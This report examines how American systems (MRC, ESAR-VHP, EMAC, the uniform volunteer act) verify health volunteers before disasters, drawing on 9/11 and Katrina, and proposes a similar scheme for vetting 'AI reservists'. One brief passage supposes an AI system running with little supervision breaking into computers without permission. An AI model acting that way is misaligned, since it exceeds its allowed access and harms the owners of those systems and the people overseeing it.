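# Advance credentialing of emergency health volunteers as a model for pre-vetted AI reservists

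## Why health volunteers came to be checked before disasters

Advance credentialing means checking health professionals' identity, licenses and training before a disaster, so that a hospital or relief agency can put them to work quickly. Three American systems do this checking or depend on it. The Medical Reserve Corps (MRC) is a network of local volunteer units. The Emergency System for Advance Registration of Volunteer Health Professionals (ESAR-VHP) is a set of state registries. The Emergency Management Assistance Compact (EMAC) is an agreement under which states lend each other people and equipment. The MRC and ESAR-VHP both began in 2002 in response to the attacks of September 11, 2001. Together, the three systems are a possible model for vetting AI reservists, outside experts who would do temporary AI safety or security work in a crisis.

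### The volunteers of September 11

New York State's call for help after the September 11 attacks drew 75,000 responses, including at least 8,000 from medical providers within the first few hours, according to *The Legal Framework for Meeting Surge Capacity* (Hodge, Gable and Calves, 2005). Many other people offered help without waiting for a call. In *Here are lessons learned from volunteers on 9/11* (2002), Suzanne Pugh, the nurse manager of the emergency department at Saint Vincents Hospital in Manhattan, described thousands of phone calls and hundreds of nurses who turned up unasked. Some were driving in from Maryland and Pennsylvania. Emergency planners use the term "spontaneous volunteers" for people who offer help after a disaster begins and don't belong to a response organization.

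Some hospital administrators in Lower Manhattan reported that they could not use the professionals who showed up because they could not confirm their identities, licenses or training. Telephone service had broken down, so the hospitals could not reach anyone who would know. Hospital Peer Review's *Reader Question* carried a warning against planning to do real credentialing in those conditions, since a hospital with jammed phones cannot call Albany, the state capital.

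At Saint Vincents, however, human resources staff were able to check volunteers' licenses online on the day. Pugh still thought the emergency department was the last place to put a stranger. Even with a license in hand, she said in *Joint Commission Update* (2002), these were "unknown" clinicians, and she worried about what they knew, their lack of orientation and the hospital's liability.

Hospitals and volunteers both had reason to worry about liability. Hodge and colleagues explain that courts have held that hospitals have a duty to choose competent physicians and investigate their credentials. A hospital that skips the investigation may be sued for its own negligence, and it may also be liable for a volunteer's mistakes much as it would be for an employee's. The laws that shield individual volunteers rarely cover the hospital. Volunteers' malpractice insurance might not extend to disaster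 work, and workers' compensation does not automatically cover unpaid people. Turning help away also carried some legal risk, because patients may sue a hospital if its failure to staff up for a surge leads to substandard care.

The volunteers were also hard to manage. Scores of nurses went straight to the disaster site, and Laura Giles, Pugh's counterpart at Mount Sinai Medical Center, called this "a logistical nightmare". The people in charge did not know who was there, and the volunteers did not know whom to report to. The American Red Cross received about 22,000 offers in two and a half weeks and processed 15,570 volunteers. For *A Need to Help*, Lowe and Fothergill interviewed 20 spontaneous volunteers and three Red Cross professionals within a month of the attacks. One of the volunteers, a writer who spoke Korean, got into a center for victims' families by telling the guards, falsely,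 that another site had sent her to translate. The center could use her Korean, but the same lie would presumably have worked for someone with worse motives.

This is weaker evidence for advance credentialing than it first looks, because hospitals also had few patients to treat on September 11. Masci and Bass describe doctors and nurses pacing beside lines of empty stretchers, waiting for wounded who never came. A volunteer at the Chelsea Piers triage station saw perhaps five people, and patients stopped arriving at Saint Vincents by early afternoon. Hospitals could not quickly sort a crowd of volunteers they did not know, but these accounts contain no evidence that anyone went untreated as a result. Hurricane Katrina was a harder test four years later.

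One small group of volunteers did arrive smoothly. The chairman of another hospital asked Saint Vincents whether it needed ophthalmologists, and it accepted three, who came quickly. Their own hospital vouched for them, although they were not on a registry. Pugh later advised volunteers to report to their home hospital first and let it send them on. She said her department would in future rely only on its own staff and on volunteers it already knew.

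### From an offer of help to useful work

"Vetted" can mean several things, and the New York accounts run them together. A volunteer has to clear eight steps before she is any use, though not always in this order:

1. Identity: she is the person she claims to be.
2. Competence: she has the license, training and experience she claims, and they suit the job. The best check is primary-source verification, which means confirming a credential with the body that issued it and not from a copy that she supplies.
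3. Legal authority: the law of the place where she will work allows her to do the work.
4. Trustworthiness: a background check, that is, a search of criminal and other records, turns up no reason to keep her away from patients, drugs or sensitive information.
5. The host's permission: the hospital or agency where she would work (the host) agrees to take her and decides what she may do.
6. Availability: she is free and willing to come that week, and her regular employer can spare her.
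7. Activation: someone with the authority to do so issues the formal call that turns a registered person into a deployed one.
8. Travel: she gets there. After September 11 planes and trains stopped running, which held up the Red Cross's own national disaster staff.

A registry can verify volunteers' identity and competence months before a disaster, and a state can settle much of their legal authority and trustworthiness that early too. But these results become outdated. GAO's *Public Health Preparedness* (2020), a review by Congress's audit office, mentions a federally funded checklist for Medical Reserve Corps deployments that includes verifying medical credentials again. A host can agree in advance to accept certain people but may want to check them again when they arrive.

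Checking volunteers in advance can shorten the wait that checking causes, but it can't ensure that volunteers are available or shorten other delays. People who register with ESAR-VHP may decline a call without giving a reason, according to *Emergency System for Advance Registration of Volunteer Health Professionals (ESAR-VHP)*, from the Administration for Strategic Preparedness and Response (ASPR) in the federal Department of Health and Human Services. Activation and travel can also take a long time, and neither can begin before the disaster does. *Augmenting the Disaster Healthcare Workforce* (Iserson, 2020) reports that organized medical teams in some cases took at least ten days to be on site and working, even though their members were already credentialed and federal law allowed them to practice in any state where they deployed. It attributes much of the delay to red tape.

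### The three systems

The Medical Reserve Corps is the most local of the three. ASPR traces the idea directly to September 11, when emergency managers could not verify volunteers' backgrounds, training or credentials and so left many of them unused. President George W. Bush announced the corps in his 2002 State of the Union address, and the government launched it as a demonstration project that July (U.S. Public Health Service Commissioned Corps, 2012). The project began with 42 units, typically on federal grants of $50,000 a year. Congress wrote the corps into law in 2006, in the Pandemic and All-Hazards Preparedness Act. Each unit has a coordinator who matches volunteers to community needs, according to ASPR's *About the Office of Medical Reserve Corps (MRC)*, and the work ranges from vaccination clinics and first aid at public events to staffing emergency shelters.

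ASPR's *Answering the Call* (2025) puts the Medical Reserve Corps at almost 300,000 volunteers in over 700 units, including people with no medical training. GAO counted 102,767 health care volunteers in September 2019, and ASPR's *Medical Reserve Corps COVID-19 Report* (2022) gives a total membership of about 179,000 a few months later. By those figures, health workers made up about 57 percent of the corps.

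Congress called for ESAR-VHP in section 107 of the Public Health Security and Bioterrorism Preparedness and Response Act of 2002 (Public Law 107-188), which required the health secretary to set up advance registration for "verifying the credentials, licenses, accreditations, and hospital privileges" of professionals who volunteer in public health emergencies. Each state or territory runs its own registry under federal guidelines, and some take applications on paper. The registries cover 20 professions, from physicians and nurses to veterinarians and medical records technicians, according to ASPR's *About ESAR-VHP*, and they sort volunteers into four credential levels.

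Congress later told the secretary to link the state systems into one national network. The current statute, the U.S. Code's *Emergency system for advance registration of volunteer health professional*, set a deadline of 12 months from December 19, 2006. The secretary can offer the states common standards, but the same section gives the secretary no power to set requirements for how states grant credentials or licenses.

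EMAC is older and much broader. Congress ratified it in 1996 (Public Law 104-321), five years before the attacks, and it covers firefighters, National Guard troops and road crews as well as medical staff. It now has 55 members: all 50 states, the District of Columbia and four territories. A state can receive help only after its governor declares an emergency or disaster. It then posts a request, other states make offers, and the two sides sign an agreement that fixes the people, the mission and the estimated cost before anyone sets off. The requesting state directs the work and pays for it afterwards. The compact also gives health workers license reciprocity, meaning that one state legally recognizes a license issued by another. Because EMAC is an agreement between governments, a doctor who crosses a state line on her own initiative cannot invoke it.

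A respiratory therapist in Ohio might join her county's MRC unit, which would train her and give her a team and a coordinator. Ohio's registry would confirm her license. If the governor of another state declared an emergency and asked for respiratory therapists, Ohio could include her in its offer under EMAC if it was willing to sponsor her. The MRC and ESAR-VHP overlap by design. The statute lists MRC members among the professionals whom the state systems may verify, and Iserson notes that many ESAR-VHP registrants take part through the MRC. But a person can be on a registry without belonging to a unit, and many MRC members have no health license to verify. None of the three systems requires a hospital to let the therapist work with patients.

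### Licensing, credentialing, privileging and security clearance

That last point depends on four terms that are easy to confuse. For example, a heart surgeon from Philadelphia might offer to help at a hospital in Manhattan.

The surgeon's license is Pennsylvania's permission to practice medicine there, and it lets her practice in New York only if New York recognizes it. Credentialing means confirming with Pennsylvania's medical board that the license is current, and with her medical school and former hospitals that she trained and worked where she says she did. Privileging is the Manhattan hospital's own decision about what she may do there. The hospital could accept all her credentials and still allow her only to stitch wounds under supervision. A security clearance is a government decision that she is eligible for access to classified information. She does not need one to operate, and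 having one would not be evidence that she is a good surgeon.

Hodge and colleagues make the same distinction between credentialing and privileging, but other writers are less strict. Iserson, for instance, writes "institution-specific credentials" where a hospital would say "privileges." The distinction matters in practice because different bodies make the two decisions. A state registry can credential volunteers years ahead for every hospital in the state, while each hospital grants privileges only for itself.

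### What an AI reservist would be

An AI reservist would be an outside expert whom a government or company identifies and vets in advance for temporary AI safety or security work in a crisis. If an AI system running with little supervision broke into computers without permission, a reservist might read its logs, work out how it happened and advise on whether similar systems should stay switched on. A reservist might also evaluate an unreleased model when a company or agency needs to know within days whether the model could help someone build a weapon and has too few people to find out. Reservists might also advise officials on the theft of a model, which could involve classified intelligence about the thief.

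The host in these cases would be an AI company or a government agency, and the reservist would face the same eight steps as the surgeon, though some would be quite different. States do not license people to evaluate AI models, so there is no licensing board to ask about her competence and no license for another state to recognize. Trustworthiness probably matters more, because a reservist who copied an unreleased model could pass it to anyone, and the host could not get it back. Travel might be unnecessary if she can work from home, but a company may well insist that outsiders handle such a model only on its own premises.

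## Verified competence: the ESAR-VHP registries

The ESAR-VHP registries exist mainly to verify volunteers' competence before a disaster. The Department of Health and Human Services' *Interim Technical and Policy Guidelines, Standards, and Definitions* (2010) specifies what a state must ask people in each profession, who must confirm the answers, and how fast the state must respond to a request for volunteers.

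### One nurse, from sign-up to emergency request

Suppose a registered nurse in a Fresno hospital's intensive care unit signs up with Disaster Healthcare Volunteers (DHV), California's registry. The state's Emergency Medical Services Authority (EMSA) runs the registry, which has over 46,000 registered health professionals, according to EMSA's *DHV Volunteers Handbook 2025* (2025).

Under the federal guidelines, a nurse who registers enters her legal name, birth date, address, phone numbers and an emergency contact. She lists the languages she speaks and says whether she would work under federal direction. She also lists any other response organizations she belongs to, such as a Medical Reserve Corps unit or a federal disaster team, so that planners don't count her twice.

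She then gives her license number, the state that issued the license, its expiration date and her name exactly as it appears there, which may differ from her current name if she has married since. She also names her hospital. She can add a specialty certificate and any specialty she learned on the job, with the number of years she has practiced it.

The state now checks three of these things at their source:

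- The nursing board confirms that her license is current and "unencumbered", meaning free of any restriction on her practice. California EMSA's *DHV Brochure* (2025) describes this as an electronic check with the licensing board.
- Her hospital confirms that she works there.
- The state looks for her name on a federal list of people whom the health department's inspector general has barred from Medicare and other federal health programs, for reasons such as fraud or patient abuse.

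The registry records each result of this primary-source verification as "Success" or "Failure", with the date. The 2010 edition of the guidelines dropped the diploma check for most volunteers, on the assumption that nobody gets a license without finishing the training.

The check on the nurse's identity is weaker than it looks. The federal guidelines require a state to collect her name and birth date, but not to verify them separately. ASPR describes volunteers' identities as verified in advance, and some states may do that thoroughly. The nursing board can confirm that a nurse of that name holds that license, but not that the person registering is that nurse, so somebody still has to check that she matches the record when she arrives.

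Once she passes all three checks, she becomes a Level 1 volunteer, the highest of the four credential levels. The state must then verify her credentials again every six months, although the guidelines include a note that ASPR was keeping that interval under review.

Some months later, a county emergency agency asks the state for 20 intensive care nurses. The state has two hours to search the registry and list people to contact. Within 12 hours of the request, the county should have a first list of nurses willing to come, with each one's name, qualifications, credentials and credential level. Within 24 hours, it should have a "verified list" of those who are available. The guidelines don't define "verified" here, so a state could take it to mean calling the nursing board again or only confirming that each nurse can still come.

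The county therefore gets names within a day but may wait longer for the nurses, because none of the deadlines covers travel, arrival or the receiving hospital's approval.

These times are targets, and some states probably miss them. Under the same guidelines, every state must offer online registration, but according to ASPR's *Frequently Asked Questions*, some states may require paper applications. A state that doesn't offer online registration may also miss the two-hour target.

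Other states have done more than the rules require. Region VII DHRE's *Improved Vetting of Medical Volunteers for Disasters* describes how Nebraska connected its registry to its own licensing system so that the software can check a Nebraska license automatically. The software can also message volunteers to ask whether they are available. In the first month 213 people registered, but that does not show that Nebraska fills requests faster.

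### The four credential levels

The table gives the general definitions. Each profession also has its own requirements. Physicians and dentists, for example, must also show their federal registration to prescribe controlled drugs.

| Level | Who belongs there | Main evidence | Intended use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Professionals who now practice in a hospital, as employees or with privileges | Current license or equivalent, plus the hospital's confirmation | Hospitals |
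| 2 | Professionals who now practice somewhere else, such as a clinic or nursing home | Current license or equivalent, plus confirmation from the employer or, for a private practitioner, from a professional peer | Clinics, nursing homes, shelters |
| 3 | People who meet the basic requirements to practice in their state | Current license, or the usual certificate where the state does not license the profession | Any setting that will take them |
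| 4 | People with health education or experience but no license, such as students and retirees | Confirmation from the school or a former employer | Helping clinicians and giving basic care that the law doesn't reserve for license holders |

Volunteers at every level must not be on the inspector general's list. If a state can't verify enough to put an applicant in any of the four levels, it can't accept her as a health volunteer.

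Level 1 ranks highest because hospital representatives told ASPR that, after a license, the most important thing to know about a volunteer was whether a hospital already employed her or gave her privileges. Hospitals continually review the credentials and performance of their own staff, and the registry relies on their judgment. A clerk at the state health department can't judge how good the Fresno nurse is, but the clerk can check whether a hospital that sees her work every week still employs her.

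Level 2 allows weaker evidence. A doctor in private practice has no employer to ask, so she chooses a professional peer to confirm that she is seeing patients, and provides that person's name and phone number.

ASPR's reasons for sorting volunteers this way include reducing checks during an emergency and making it easier to share volunteers between places. Both depend on "Level 2" meaning the same thing in Ohio as in Oregon.

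### Hard cases

A surgeon who retired last year and let her license lapse goes into Level 4. If she had kept the license but stopped seeing patients, she could be in Level 3. California Globe's *California Health Care Professional Disaster Response Act* describes a California law under which a physician whose license expired less than five years ago may apply to the state medical board for a new one without paying the usual licensing and late fees. A new license could move her to Level 3, but she has to submit an application and documents, so she would do well to start before a disaster.

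The levels mostly record where people work, so a clinic doctor with no hospital privileges belongs in Level 2. This makes sense when a hospital is asking for help, but less sense otherwise. A dermatologist with hospital privileges can be in Level 1 while a family doctor who sees 30 patients a day is in Level 2, even though the family doctor would probably be more useful in an evacuation shelter. But states also have to verify physicians' specialty certificates, so a requester who looks beyond the level can tell the two doctors apart.

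The second-year nursing student is in Level 4, along with the retired surgeon. The registry's education fields record the type of degree, the school and the date awarded, but she has no degree yet. Her state would have to decide what else counts as proof, perhaps a letter from the school. A requester who sees only "Level 4" could not tell whether the volunteer has performed thousands of operations or is still in training.

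Suppose the Fresno nurse forgot to renew her license, which expired last month. Her skills haven't changed, but she can no longer legally practice. The next check would come back as "Failure", and her education and experience would put her in Level 4 at best. If the state last checked shortly before the license expired, her record could still show Level 1 for another five months. The state can prevent this because it has the expiration date on file, and a link like Nebraska's makes it easier. A suspension is harder to catch because the state can't predict it from the file.

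### What a level leaves out

The county in the example asked for intensive care nurses. The guidelines require the state to verify the specialty in which a physician has hospital privileges, but for a nurse's hospital work they require it to verify only the hospital's name and location. The state must collect her specialty certificate and years in intensive care, but it doesn't have to confirm them. The county would therefore get 20 confirmed hospital nurses whose intensive care qualifications were self-reported.

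A volunteer's level also doesn't show how skilled they are in disaster conditions. Disaster training is an optional field, so states don't have to ask about it or verify the answer if they do. A nurse could be in Level 1 without ever having worked on paper charts, with unfamiliar equipment, or in a school gym with no reliable power. Responders do get a briefing on the spot, which the guidelines call "situational orientation", but it doesn't replace experience.

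In California's system, people do much of the detailed matching of volunteers to roles. Shasta County tells volunteers to keep their own competency records up to date and explains that local commanders and the clinical managers at the receiving facility will assign roles by considering license, training and experience together. This seems sensible, but it means that someone who may never have met the volunteer makes the final judgment about competence after activation.

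Criminal background checks are optional in the federal guidelines too, and the hospital still has to decide what the nurse may do there. So "vetted", for a Level 1 nurse, means a good license, a current hospital job and no federal exclusion, all confirmed at their source within about the last six months. That is much less than the word suggests, but it is worth having because it answers the questions that some hospitals could not answer on September 11.

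### A primary source for AI safety skill

One of ASPR's three criteria for including an occupation in the registries is that "verifiable and obtainable credentials must exist". AI safety work would fail this criterion because no state licenses it.

An occupation can be included in the registries without a state license. For diagnostic medical sonographers and medical records technicians, the guidelines rely on certification and contain no license field. In 2006 only South Carolina licensed cardiovascular technologists. Where the state doesn't license them, the registry checks with a private certifying body, and ASPR publishes a list of the bodies whose certificates it accepts. AI safety lacks a certifying body that hosts already trust, but creating one would be easier than creating a licensing system in 50 states.

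"AI safety skill" also covers several different skills. Reading the logs of an AI system that broke into someone's computers is close to ordinary security work. Finding out whether an unreleased model could help a person make a pathogen takes knowledge of biology as well as machine learning. Someone excellent at one job may be useless at the other, so any credential would have to name the specialty, as a physician's does.

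Employer confirmation is the nearest equivalent to Level 1. A registry could ask an AI company, university or government institute whether Dr. Chen works there and what she does. This is easy to do and fairly hard to fake. But a nursing job implies a minimum of training because a hospital can't hire just anyone as a nurse, whereas an AI company can give anyone the title "safety researcher". A personnel office may also be willing to confirm only her title and dates. And in a crisis at one company, the best outside experts may work for its competitors, which have their own reasons to praise their staff or refuse to release them. Independent researchers would need a peer to vouch for them. In a small field, that peer probably knows the applicant's work well but may also be a friend.

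Work samples come closer to the job. Chen might submit an evaluation she designed or a report on a past incident, and two specialists could judge it. They would have to work out which parts were hers, because colleagues may have done half of it and an AI model may have written much of the code. Her most relevant work may also be confidential because it concerns unreleased models, and people with the best experience would then have little to submit. A former supervisor could help with both problems by describing what she did without sharing the work itself.

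Publications are the easiest evidence to check, because a journal or conference can confirm that a paper exists and who wrote it. They are weaker evidence that someone can do a reservist's work, which may have to be finished in a weekend rather than the year a paper can take. They also favor academics over professional security incident responders, who rarely publish. The health registries treat education similarly, placing volunteers who have a degree but no license in Level 4.

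A supervised test would measure the skill directly. The organizer could give candidates a day to work out what happened from the logs of a staged break-in, or to find a flaw planted in a model. Someone would watch to make sure that they did the work themselves or used only the tools they would have on the job. The organizer would then be the primary source, and any host could ask it whether and when Chen passed.

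The main drawback is that somebody has to write the tests, keep them secret, grade them and replace them as models change. Senior people may also refuse to sit an exam. Until reservists who passed have worked in real emergencies, nobody can know whether the test predicts how well people perform in them.

Tests combined with employer confirmation look like the best basis, since a test shows that a person can do the task and her employer can confirm that she still does it. Publications and work samples would serve for people without a suitable employer, or for deciding whom to test. The hypothetical scheme below applies this idea and would give each person a separate grade for each specialty.

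| Illustrative grade | Evidence | Who confirms it | Possible role in a crisis |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Passed a supervised test in the specialty within the past year and now does that work | Test organizer and employer | Leads a piece of the investigation |
| B | Now does the work and has a relevant sample, but no recent test | Employer and two specialist reviewers | Works under a grade A reservist |
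| C | Published or did relevant work in the past, but does not do it now | Publisher, co-authors or former employer | Reviews findings and advises |
| D | Has a degree or experience in a neighboring field | University or employer | Supports the team |

This scheme would handle the hard cases somewhat better. A doctoral student who wrote a good paper on model evaluation would start at grade C, even if she were among the best people available. But she could move to grade A within weeks if a test showed her ability and her university confirmed that she was currently doing such work, whereas the nursing student has to wait for her license. A retired researcher would stay at grade C however well she did on the test. That may be too strict, and a real scheme might give a recent test more weight.

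The one-year limit is a guess. Six months suits the health registries because a nurse's license can lapse or a board can restrict it, while nursing itself changes slowly. For an AI reservist, the bigger risk is that her knowledge will become outdated as the systems change. Her grade also wouldn't indicate whether a host should trust her with an unreleased model.

### California's registry of AI auditors

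On September 9, 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom signed AB 1405, which creates a California registry of people who check AI systems. The text of the law, in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), gives the state's Government Operations Agency until January 1, 2029 to set up the AI Auditor Registry on its website. From that date, nobody may offer, sell or conduct a "covered AI audit" in California without registering.

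Under the law, an "AI auditor" is any individual or firm that assesses AI systems or models for somebody else. A covered audit examines the internal controls, processes or systems that an AI system needs to comply with state law, so an expert who joined a company for a week to trace a break-in would probably not be conducting one. The registry is also likely to be a list of firms, because an auditor has to supply a business name and contact details, and the law does not require a firm to name the individuals who do its audits.

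The law does very little to verify competence. An auditor sends the agency:

- the California laws under which it conducts audits
- any relevant certifications or accreditations it holds
- a description of itself and its services, in at most 500 words
- its standard operating procedure, with the standards it applies and the basis for any claims about the accuracy of its methods

The agency publishes this information, but the law doesn't require it to contact the issuers of the certifications, and an auditor doesn't need to have any. The agency must post a statement next to the entries that registration is not a recommendation or endorsement by the state. On this evidence alone, a registered auditor would not reach even Level 4 of ESAR-VHP, which requires the state to confirm a volunteer's education or experience with the school or employer.

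A firm registered as an auditor must make sure that the people on an audit "collectively possess the knowledge, skills, and abilities" to do it competently. The main check on this comes after a complaint, when the agency may investigate and can remove the auditor after giving notice and a chance to fix the problem. The agency may also adopt further professional standards, including standards of competence, and could include an actual test in them before 2029.

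One group, accountants, does bring a license to the registry. The law treats a registered auditor with a California accountancy license as meeting its rules on competence and independence if she follows her profession's standards, which require competence in the work she accepts. The license is evidence that she can audit, but not that she can find a flaw in an AI model.

The California Chamber of Commerce made much the same complaint about an earlier draft. According to Citizen Portal, its witness told a legislative committee that the bill was "premature" because AI auditing had no objective standards for judging auditors, and that a registry without such standards would breed distrust. The head of the Transparency Coalition, which supported the bill, compared AI audits to audited financial statements and called the bill "a good first step". The Chamber represents businesses that may have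 to pay for these audits, but the final text partly supports its complaint, since it requires auditors to follow widely recognized industry standards only "to the extent appropriate standards are available". Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, who welcomed the law, told CIO Dive that safety auditing works best against a defined set of expectations.

The conflict-of-interest rules are stricter and more useful as a model. A firm may not assign someone to audit a company where, in the past 12 months, she had a job with material responsibility for the subject of the audit. She may not seek a job with the company during the audit, and auditors may not evaluate their own work. Similar rules would suit an AI reserve, though a strict 12-month rule would also exclude recent employees, who may understand the company's systems better than anyone else outside it.

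SB 813, a companion law that Newsom signed the same day, may do more about expertise. It sets up a voluntary framework for "independent verification organizations" that assess AI systems. *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from Sen. Jerry McNerney's office, lists requirements to ensure that these organizations have appropriate expertise and use credible methods. The law takes effect on January 1, 2027, and its value to a reserve would depend on whether the state demands proof of that expertise or accepts a description of it. Although any approval would go to an organization and a reserve calls up individuals, a registry could ask an approved organization which of its staff do the evaluations, much as California can ask a Fresno hospital whether a nurse works there.

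## Legal authority: practicing under another state's license

The Fresno nurse's Level 1 record confirms that she has a California license, but it doesn't let her use that license in Arizona. Joining a Medical Reserve Corps unit wouldn't either, according to the drafters' notes in the *Uniform Emergency Volunteer Health Practitioners Act* (2007), which the Uniform Law Commission, a body of lawyers, wrote for all the states to adopt. A volunteer needs authority from another source, such as a compact between states, a statute or a governor's order.

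### Article V of EMAC

EMAC's license reciprocity comes from Article V, which is a single long sentence in the U.S. Congress' *Public Law 104-321* (1996). Suppose that Louisiana wants the Ohio respiratory therapist after a hurricane. Taken clause by clause, Article V works like this:

1. The license: it covers "any person" with a "license, certificate, or other permit" from a member state that shows a professional, mechanical or other skill. The therapist's Ohio license counts, and so would a crane operator's. A certificate from a private body would not count by itself.
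2. The request: Louisiana must have asked for the help. Under Article III, the request has to pass between officials whom the two states have authorized to make and receive it. Louisiana can ask by phone and confirm in writing within 30 days. It has to say what kind of people it needs, how many, for how long, and where they should report.
3. The recognition: Louisiana then treats the therapist as if it had licensed her, for work that uses her skill. She doesn't have to apply for anything.
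4. The emergency: the work must help to meet "a declared emergency or disaster", and under Article IV the governor of the receiving state has to make that declaration.
5. The limits: Louisiana's governor may add conditions "by executive order or otherwise". The governor could, for example, let visiting therapists work only in hospitals, or only under a Louisiana doctor.

Even a Louisiana hospital that is desperate for the therapist can't trigger any of this itself.

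### Why a private volunteer may fall outside the compact

Article V uses the phrase "any person", so it seems to cover a therapist who works for a private hospital. Two later articles create the difficulty because they determine who pays if something goes wrong.

Article VI protects the "officers or employees" of the sending state from lawsuits over good-faith mistakes, though not over gross negligence or recklessness. It also makes them agents of the requesting state, which may be liable for their mistakes. Article VIII makes the sending state pay injury and death benefits to "members of the emergency forces of that state". The therapist isn't an Ohio employee, and it is unclear whether a volunteer counts as a member of Ohio's emergency forces.

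Lopez, Kershner and Penn point out in *EMAC Volunteers* that most health practitioners don't work for the government. They expect a state probably won't send volunteers whose mistakes could expose it to lawsuits. The therapist may also decide she can't go, since she could face a malpractice claim in Louisiana and might have no workers' compensation if she fell through a damaged floor.

Ohio can't pass a law that protects an Ohio volunteer from liability in every state because, as Lopez and colleagues explain, one state can't take away the right of people injured in another to sue in their own courts. EMAC's protection works because every state has enacted it, including whichever one needs help.

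The usual solution is to turn the volunteer into a temporary agent of the sending state, so that the compact treats her like a state employee. During Hurricane Katrina many states did this with hurried agreements or executive orders, according to the Uniform Law Commission. A state can also settle the matter by statute beforehand. When Lopez and colleagues compared four states in 2013, the results were uneven:

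- Indiana had the clearest rule. Members of its Mobile Support Units, who may be retired, self-employed or unemployed, count as Indiana employees when they deploy under EMAC. Those without other coverage might get only medical treatment and burial expenses if they are hurt or killed.
- Utah could add volunteers to its emergency forces and give them workers' compensation for medical care. Its law did not say that they were employees for liability purposes, and Utah had never tested the question.
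- New York protected "affiliated volunteers" who had duties under an emergency plan, but it was uncertain whether they counted as state employees outside New York. Some of its rules on injury benefits applied clearly only after an "attack".
- Florida had two conflicting rules. One protected volunteers much like state employees, and the other seemed to leave them open to claims of ordinary negligence.

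Lopez and colleagues recommend that states sign advance agreements naming the exact statutes that protect a volunteer. Utah did something similar for the 2002 Winter Olympics, when it agreed to extend liability protection to volunteer health practitioners from Colorado, Wyoming, New Mexico and Arizona.

The number of people who stay home because of liability is less certain. Some advocates for injured patients told the Uniform Law Commission that volunteers come anyway and that patients rarely sue them. The commission looked for data on both points and found hardly any. There is better evidence that liability affects organizations. When planning for a flu pandemic, the American Red Cross said it could not commit volunteers to local overflow facilities without liability coverage and safety measures. After the 2005 hurricanes, the Medical Reserve Corps reported that health professionals in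 Red Cross shelters could give only basic care because of liability concerns.

### Hurricane Katrina

Katrina reached the Gulf Coast on August 29, 2005. Lopez and colleagues report that EMAC moved about 66,000 people in response, compared with 26 support staff for New York in 2001. Most were National Guard troops, whose legal status was not in doubt, but private medical teams had more trouble.

The best-known case is MED-1, a mobile hospital from Charlotte, North Carolina, with 113 beds and two 53-foot trailers. The Department of Homeland Security paid for it, and Hurricane Katrina was its first real mission, according to Nextgov's *The maiden voyage of MED-1* (2005). The Uniform Law Commission quotes a report that on Sunday, six days after the storm, the convoy was on a gravel lot 70 miles north of New Orleans. For several days, Louisiana officials had not let it deploy to the city. A surgeon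 complained that the team had traveled for 30 hours and was now stuck a few miles from people who needed it.

MED-1 opened in Mississippi instead. Garment (2005), in *Mobile Hospital Up and Running*, cites an Associated Press report that it opened on September 6, eight days after landfall, and blames "red tape" in Louisiana. The hospital was useful in Mississippi because storm surge and wind had damaged many communities there as badly as flooding had damaged New Orleans, according to *Use of an innovative design mobile hospital in the medical response* (2007).

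Licensing probably didn't stop MED-1, although the commission uses the case to argue for recognizing licenses. The staff said they had no assignment from government officials in Louisiana, according to California Healthline's *Federal Officials Assess Medical Needs in the Wake of Hurricane Katrina*. The team did have its own state's support. Duke Health's *Duke Helps State Effort to Establish Emergency Field Hospital in Louisiana* describes nine nurses, paramedics, pharmacists and other volunteers from one of North Carolina's medical assistance teams who joined two other such teams to back up the hospital. In EMAC's terms, MED-1 lacked a request from Louisiana, and without one the convoy could have stayed on the gravel lot even if the state had recognized every license.

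Northwest Medical Teams, a volunteer group that the commission places in Seattle, is a better example of a licensing problem. It could not deploy its people for several days because nobody was sure whether the affected states would recognize their licenses. The commission also describes practitioners who waited in long lines, did general labor or stayed home for fear of being sued, but it doesn't say how many there were. Others treated patients anyway and risked penalties for practicing without a license. Foxhall gives much the same account when writing about the origins of the uniform act.

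Louisiana did, however, have a waiver. A state health official said that out-of-state professionals could work if they showed a valid license from home, and that the state had to keep renewing the order because it needed so many of them. In one volunteer's account from the University at Buffalo (2006), Louisiana health officials "quickly credentialed" his group when it reached Baton Rouge, sent two members to treat evacuated patients at a university field house, and told the other two to be ready to leave for New Orleans at 5 a.m. the next day.

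So the waiver helped people who reached the right office. But each affected state had its own procedure, and with communications down, volunteers in other states could not easily learn it. The commission blames this confusion for much of the delay.

Two groups of volunteers avoided the problem. The federal health department activated almost 200 Medical Reserve Corps volunteers, and federal health workers, even temporary ones, don't need a license from the state where they serve. Oklahoma used its database to call up Medical Reserve Corps members for shelters that could take up to 5,000 evacuees, and had them at work within a day. Those volunteers were already in Oklahoma, so they didn't need another state to recognize their licenses.

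### The uniform act: recognition through registration

The Uniform Law Commission approved most of its act in July 2006, less than a year after Katrina, and added the sections on liability and workers' compensation in 2007. The act's main innovation is to let a registry entry replace a state's request.

Nevada adopted the act in 2011. If it declared an emergency after an earthquake, the Fresno nurse could work there under the model text as though Nevada had licensed her, on three conditions:

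- Her California license is in good standing.
- She belongs to a qualifying registration system. California's registry counts, and so do Medical Reserve Corps units and systems run by disaster relief organizations, licensing boards, professional associations or large hospitals.
- She works for a host that operates in Nevada, such as a hospital or a Red Cross shelter.

Nevada doesn't have to request the volunteer from California or approve her individually. Its officials or the hospital may ask the registry who she is and whether her license is in good standing, but the model text doesn't let the state review her qualifications again. The drafters wanted the system to keep working when phones were down and officials were busy, so they strongly recommend checking with the registry but don't require it.

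A qualifying registration system must accept applications "before or during an emergency", because a very large disaster may need more people than have already signed up. The nurse could therefore register on the day of the earthquake, as long as the system can confirm her license before she treats anyone. A nurse who drove to Nevada and started helping without registering would get no authority from the act.

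The receiving state can limit how long volunteers practice, where they work and which professions may come. Volunteers must also stay within the rules of both the receiving state and the state where they mainly practice. The commission gives the example of a nurse who mostly works in Illinois but also has an Arkansas license that lets her prescribe drugs without a doctor's involvement. If Illinois doesn't let her do that, she can't do it as a volunteer in Louisiana either. The act also withholds its protections from anyone whose license is suspended in any state, and it requires states to report misconduct to one another.

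The commission offered two versions of the liability rule. The broader one protects paid and unpaid volunteers from claims of ordinary negligence, and it protects the organizations that send or use them from liability for those mistakes. The narrower one covers only volunteers who receive no more than about $500 a year for the work, not counting expenses or continued salary from their regular employers, and leaves the liability of organizations to existing state law. The receiving state provides workers' compensation to injured volunteers who have no other coverage.

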